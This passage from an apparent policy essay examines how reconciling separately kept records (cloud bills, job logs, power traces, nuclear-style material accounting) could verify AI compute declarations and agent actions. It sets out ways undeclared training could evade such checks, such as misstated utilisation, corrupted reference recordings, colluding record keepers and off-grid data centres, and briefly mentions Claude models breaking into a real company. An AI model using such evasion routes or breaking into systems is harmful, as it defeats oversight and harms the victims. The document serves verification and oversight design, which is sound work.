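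A shared ledger also removes the disagreement that makes separate records useful. If a developer and a cloud company settle on a wrong figure before they write it down, no second record will contradict it. A shared ledger also doesn't cover what happened outside it. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, found that public ledgers show payments and their order, but not whether anyone delivered the service. They add that even a system that records all its own decisions can't prove that nobody acted outside it, so someone independent has to test that claim.

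### One month at a hypothetical data centre

Computing is probably the easiest AI activity to reconcile by totals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that high-end chips, unlike datasets or algorithms, are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space. The industry already bills by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour.

The figures below are invented. A developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days.

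| Item | Whose record | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 × 30 × 24) | Cloud company | 7,200,000 |
| Declared jobs | Developer | 6,600,000 |
| Idle time | Data-centre operator | 450,000 |
| Unexplained | | 150,000 |

The unexplained part is 2.1 per cent of the total. To turn it into operations, an auditor can use a formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

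operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation (the share of peak speed it achieves). The gap of 150,000 chip-hours is then 150,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10²³ operations. That is about fifty times the compute used to train Open-1B and about two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3.

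The gap may have an ordinary cause, such as broken chips or jobs that crashed before they wrote a log. How much it matters also depends on the rule. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the gap would cover only about 2 per cent of a run that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the general point that the developer has to show only that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

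Measurement error can nearly hide the gap. If the meter used for the capacity figure could read 2 per cent too high, the true total might be 7,056,000 chip-hours, leaving only 6,000 unexplained, a discrepancy few investigators would pursue.

Over a year, the same monthly gap adds up to 1.8 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Annual accounts would expose it if the metering errors were random, because random errors partly cancel. If the monthly error stays within 144,000 chip-hours 95 per cent of the time and is as likely to be high as low, the annual error should stay within about 500,000 (144,000 × √12), well below the gap. But a meter that always read 2 per cent high would account for about 1.73 million of the gap, and adding more months wouldn't help. The auditor would have to check the meter against another one.

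Utilisation, the share of peak speed at which the chips ran, is a much larger source of uncertainty. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Suppose the developer tells the auditor that its declared jobs ran at 30 per cent, but they ran at 40 per cent. The jobs then took 4.95 million chip-hours, leaving another 1.65 million for undeclared work. The table would not show this difference, which is eleven times the visible gap.

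The totals also would not show what the computing was for. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies probably track their computing closely to control costs and plan ahead, and the hard part is sorting it into categories. So reconciled totals would not have replaced METR's dropped check of how Anthropic divided its computing.

### Checking declared computing against measurements

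A developer can support a claim that it did not run a forbidden job by accounting for all of its computing. If it proves what each job was, and the jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity, there was no capacity left for a forbidden one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has trained no model above a certain size.

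Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with utilisation. The simplest is to assume that every declared job ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

An inspector who assumed 40 per cent in the hypothetical would credit the developer with only 4.95 million chip-hours. A developer could then no longer hide chip-hours this way, but an honest one that ran at 30 per cent would seem to be hiding 1.65 million. To avoid this, inspectors could help honest developers become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, or use a figure that developers achieve in practice rather than a theoretical maximum.

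Another way is to estimate the chips' operations from physical measurements such as power use. But training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips do more operations than the declared job strictly requires. The inspector would therefore have to limit how much repetition counts.

The third way is to check whether the chips' power use looks like the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an Nvidia H200 chip. A probe on the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering users or training. A program learned what the declared work (idling and answering) looked like and flagged anything else. It needed no examples of forbidden work. This matters because two earlier systems that learned from such examples were much worse at spotting some disguises they hadn't seen.

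The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the test used one chip running a small model of 168 million weights, and frontier training uses many thousands of chips at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a whole facility's power draw to study how to find undeclared training in it.

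Kimpson's method depends on the reference recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the inspector knows something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted work and raise no alarm. Inspectors can run known training to check that the monitor flags it, but this doesn't expose every corrupted recording. Making the recording under supervision would be safer.

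### Lessons from nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have compared separately kept records for decades. For each plant and period they calculate the material unaccounted for, using an equation in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount staff measure at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50, ships 40 and measures 109 at the end, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

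The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants for the United Nations, distinguishes countable items from bulk material. If the number of fuel rods doesn't match the records, someone has made a mistake or taken a rod. With powders and liquids, inspectors expect some difference because every measurement has some error. Chips are countable like fuel rods, so an inventory of them should balance exactly, but operations are more like powder, so some difference in their totals is expected.

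The closest precedent for central reconciliation is the IAEA's "transit matching". When one country or plant ships nuclear material to another, both report it, and the IAEA matches the shipment with the receipt. Every six months it sends member states the results and asks about any problems. This process has nearly all the parts of the proposal: a central body, a fixed interval, parties that report separately and follow-up on mismatches.

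Measurement error has been a lasting weakness. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2 per cent at uranium enrichment plants and 1 per cent at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that handled a tonne of plutonium a year, 1 per cent would be 10 kilograms. Dawn reported in January 2003 that a plant at Tokaimura in Japan had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than first estimated. The missing amount was enough for 25 bombs at about eight kilograms each.

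A Japanese official mostly blamed measurement and calculation. The IAEA agreed that the plant had measured its waste incorrectly and remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. It expected the corrected figures to fit its own independent data. That explanation is probably right, but supporting it required measurements from outside the plant. The physicist Marvin Miller had already argued in 1990 that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

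A leak at the THORP reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England, shows how accurate accounts can still fail. In mid-2004, according to Modern Power Systems, the gap between what entered the plant and what staff could account for was 0.59 per cent, slightly above the permitted 0.45, but staff weren't concerned. When the gap reached 3 per cent in March 2005, they assumed someone had made a calculation error. A camera inspection in April found 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and other material, on the floor of a sealed cell.

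The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) explains why nobody acted sooner. Staff believed a modern plant could not lose so much material, so they assumed the error was in the paperwork. They also expected an alarm to warn them of any leak, but the alarm had gone off falsely more than 100 times in nine months, and operators had investigated only two of those cases. The reconciliation worked as far as the third step but failed when people had to explain the difference and escalate it. Anthropic's staff dismissed correct warnings about training environments in much the same way.

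### How reconciliation can fail

No frontier developer appears to have published a reconciliation of its records with those of other parties. The evidence on AI comes from small tests like Kimpson's and from Doğru's software, which has run at one site since July 2026.

Two records may agree only because they come from the same source. If a cloud company calculates its bill from the scheduling software that also writes the developer's job log, a job that bypasses the scheduler is missing from both. Doğru notes that one company often runs both the gateway and the database, and can then suppress entries in each. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud bill to compare with its job log.

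The remedy is to trace each figure back to the device that first measured it and to add a measurement that the developer doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a measurement for data traffic. An outside party would hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched this record. The electricity company's meter already provides a cruder independent measurement.

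Separate parties can also collude. A cloud company may not want to embarrass a large customer, and Baker and colleagues consider that a chip maker might misstate its chips' speed to help a developer from the same country. Inspectors could test the chips against others whose speed they know. But if all the record keepers falsify their records consistently, comparing the records will not expose the lie. Adding parties helps mainly because more people have to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to short private meetings with inspectors, so that a whistleblower would not stand out.

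Errors that cancel are easier to remedy because the central body can match individual jobs or use weighted sums. In the hypothetical, the developer might hide 150,000 chip-hours by overstating a declared job by the same amount. The cloud company's records would expose this if they listed each job. If the developer rented the whole cluster and ran its own scheduler, the cloud company would know only the total, and someone would have to recompute part of the job to see how long it takes.

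#### Activity that nobody recorded

Reconciliation can't directly find something that is missing from every record, but it can sometimes estimate how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method works for overlapping logs:

estimated total = entries in log A × entries in log B ÷ entries in both

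Suppose an agent's log contains 900 actions, a tool provider's log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The provider's log includes 80 per cent of the actions in the agent's log. If it also includes 80 per cent of all actions, there were 1,000 in total. The two logs together contain 980, so about 20 are in neither.

The estimate assumes that the two logs lose entries independently. If an overload makes both drop the same entries, the estimate will be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested the idea on a system that lost records by itself. With only the two logs, the estimated range contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. When the researchers also had a record of the system's state after the actions, the range contained the true number in 269. An auditor should therefore look for lasting effects of the actions, such as changed files or sent emails,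 as well as a second log.

The method doesn't help if a developer uses a secret data centre. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes to limit how much hidden computing a country could have by accounting for the electricity on its national grid. It leaves out power generated off the grid, a large omission because a developer could build its own generators. Shavit points out that governments may also be unable to locate many of the chips that companies have already sold, so a training run small enough to fit on those chips could escape any system of chip records.

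#### Harm between the dates

A monthly comparison can detect a problem up to a month late, and investigating it takes more time. Each run in which a Claude model broke into a real company was over within two days, so reconciliation could not have stopped any of them. It might still have revealed the January break-in by March instead of August. Live monitors are better for stopping an agent, and reconciliation can show whether the monitors covered everything they should have.

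Shorter intervals reduce the delay but increase the work and the number of clock problems at the boundaries. The IAEA makes interim checks between its main inventories to detect problems in time, and an AI body could add some at random dates. The parties also have to keep their records until the comparison is finished. OpenAI normally deletes some output logs after about 30 days, so if a monthly reconciliation began after the month ended, some of those logs would already be gone.

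#### The central body itself

A body that held detailed records from several competing developers would be a better target for thieves than any single developer. It can reduce the risk by collecting hashes and totals first, and asking for the underlying entries only where something doesn't match. Inspectors can also read some records on site, so that the records never leave the developer's premises. Baker and colleagues note that IAEA inspectors read the logs of measuring devices this way, under the supervision of the facility's owner.

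Capture is harder to prevent because the body decides which explanations to accept. Its staff would deal with the same few companies every month and might come to treat each unexplained gap as another paperwork error. Like an auditor, the body would need pooled funding and staff whom the developers did not choose. Somebody could plant false mismatches to see whether the staff pursue them. A second team could reopen a random sample of closed mismatches, much as in the return visits in Gujarat. The body could also publish how many mismatches remain unexplained and how old they are.
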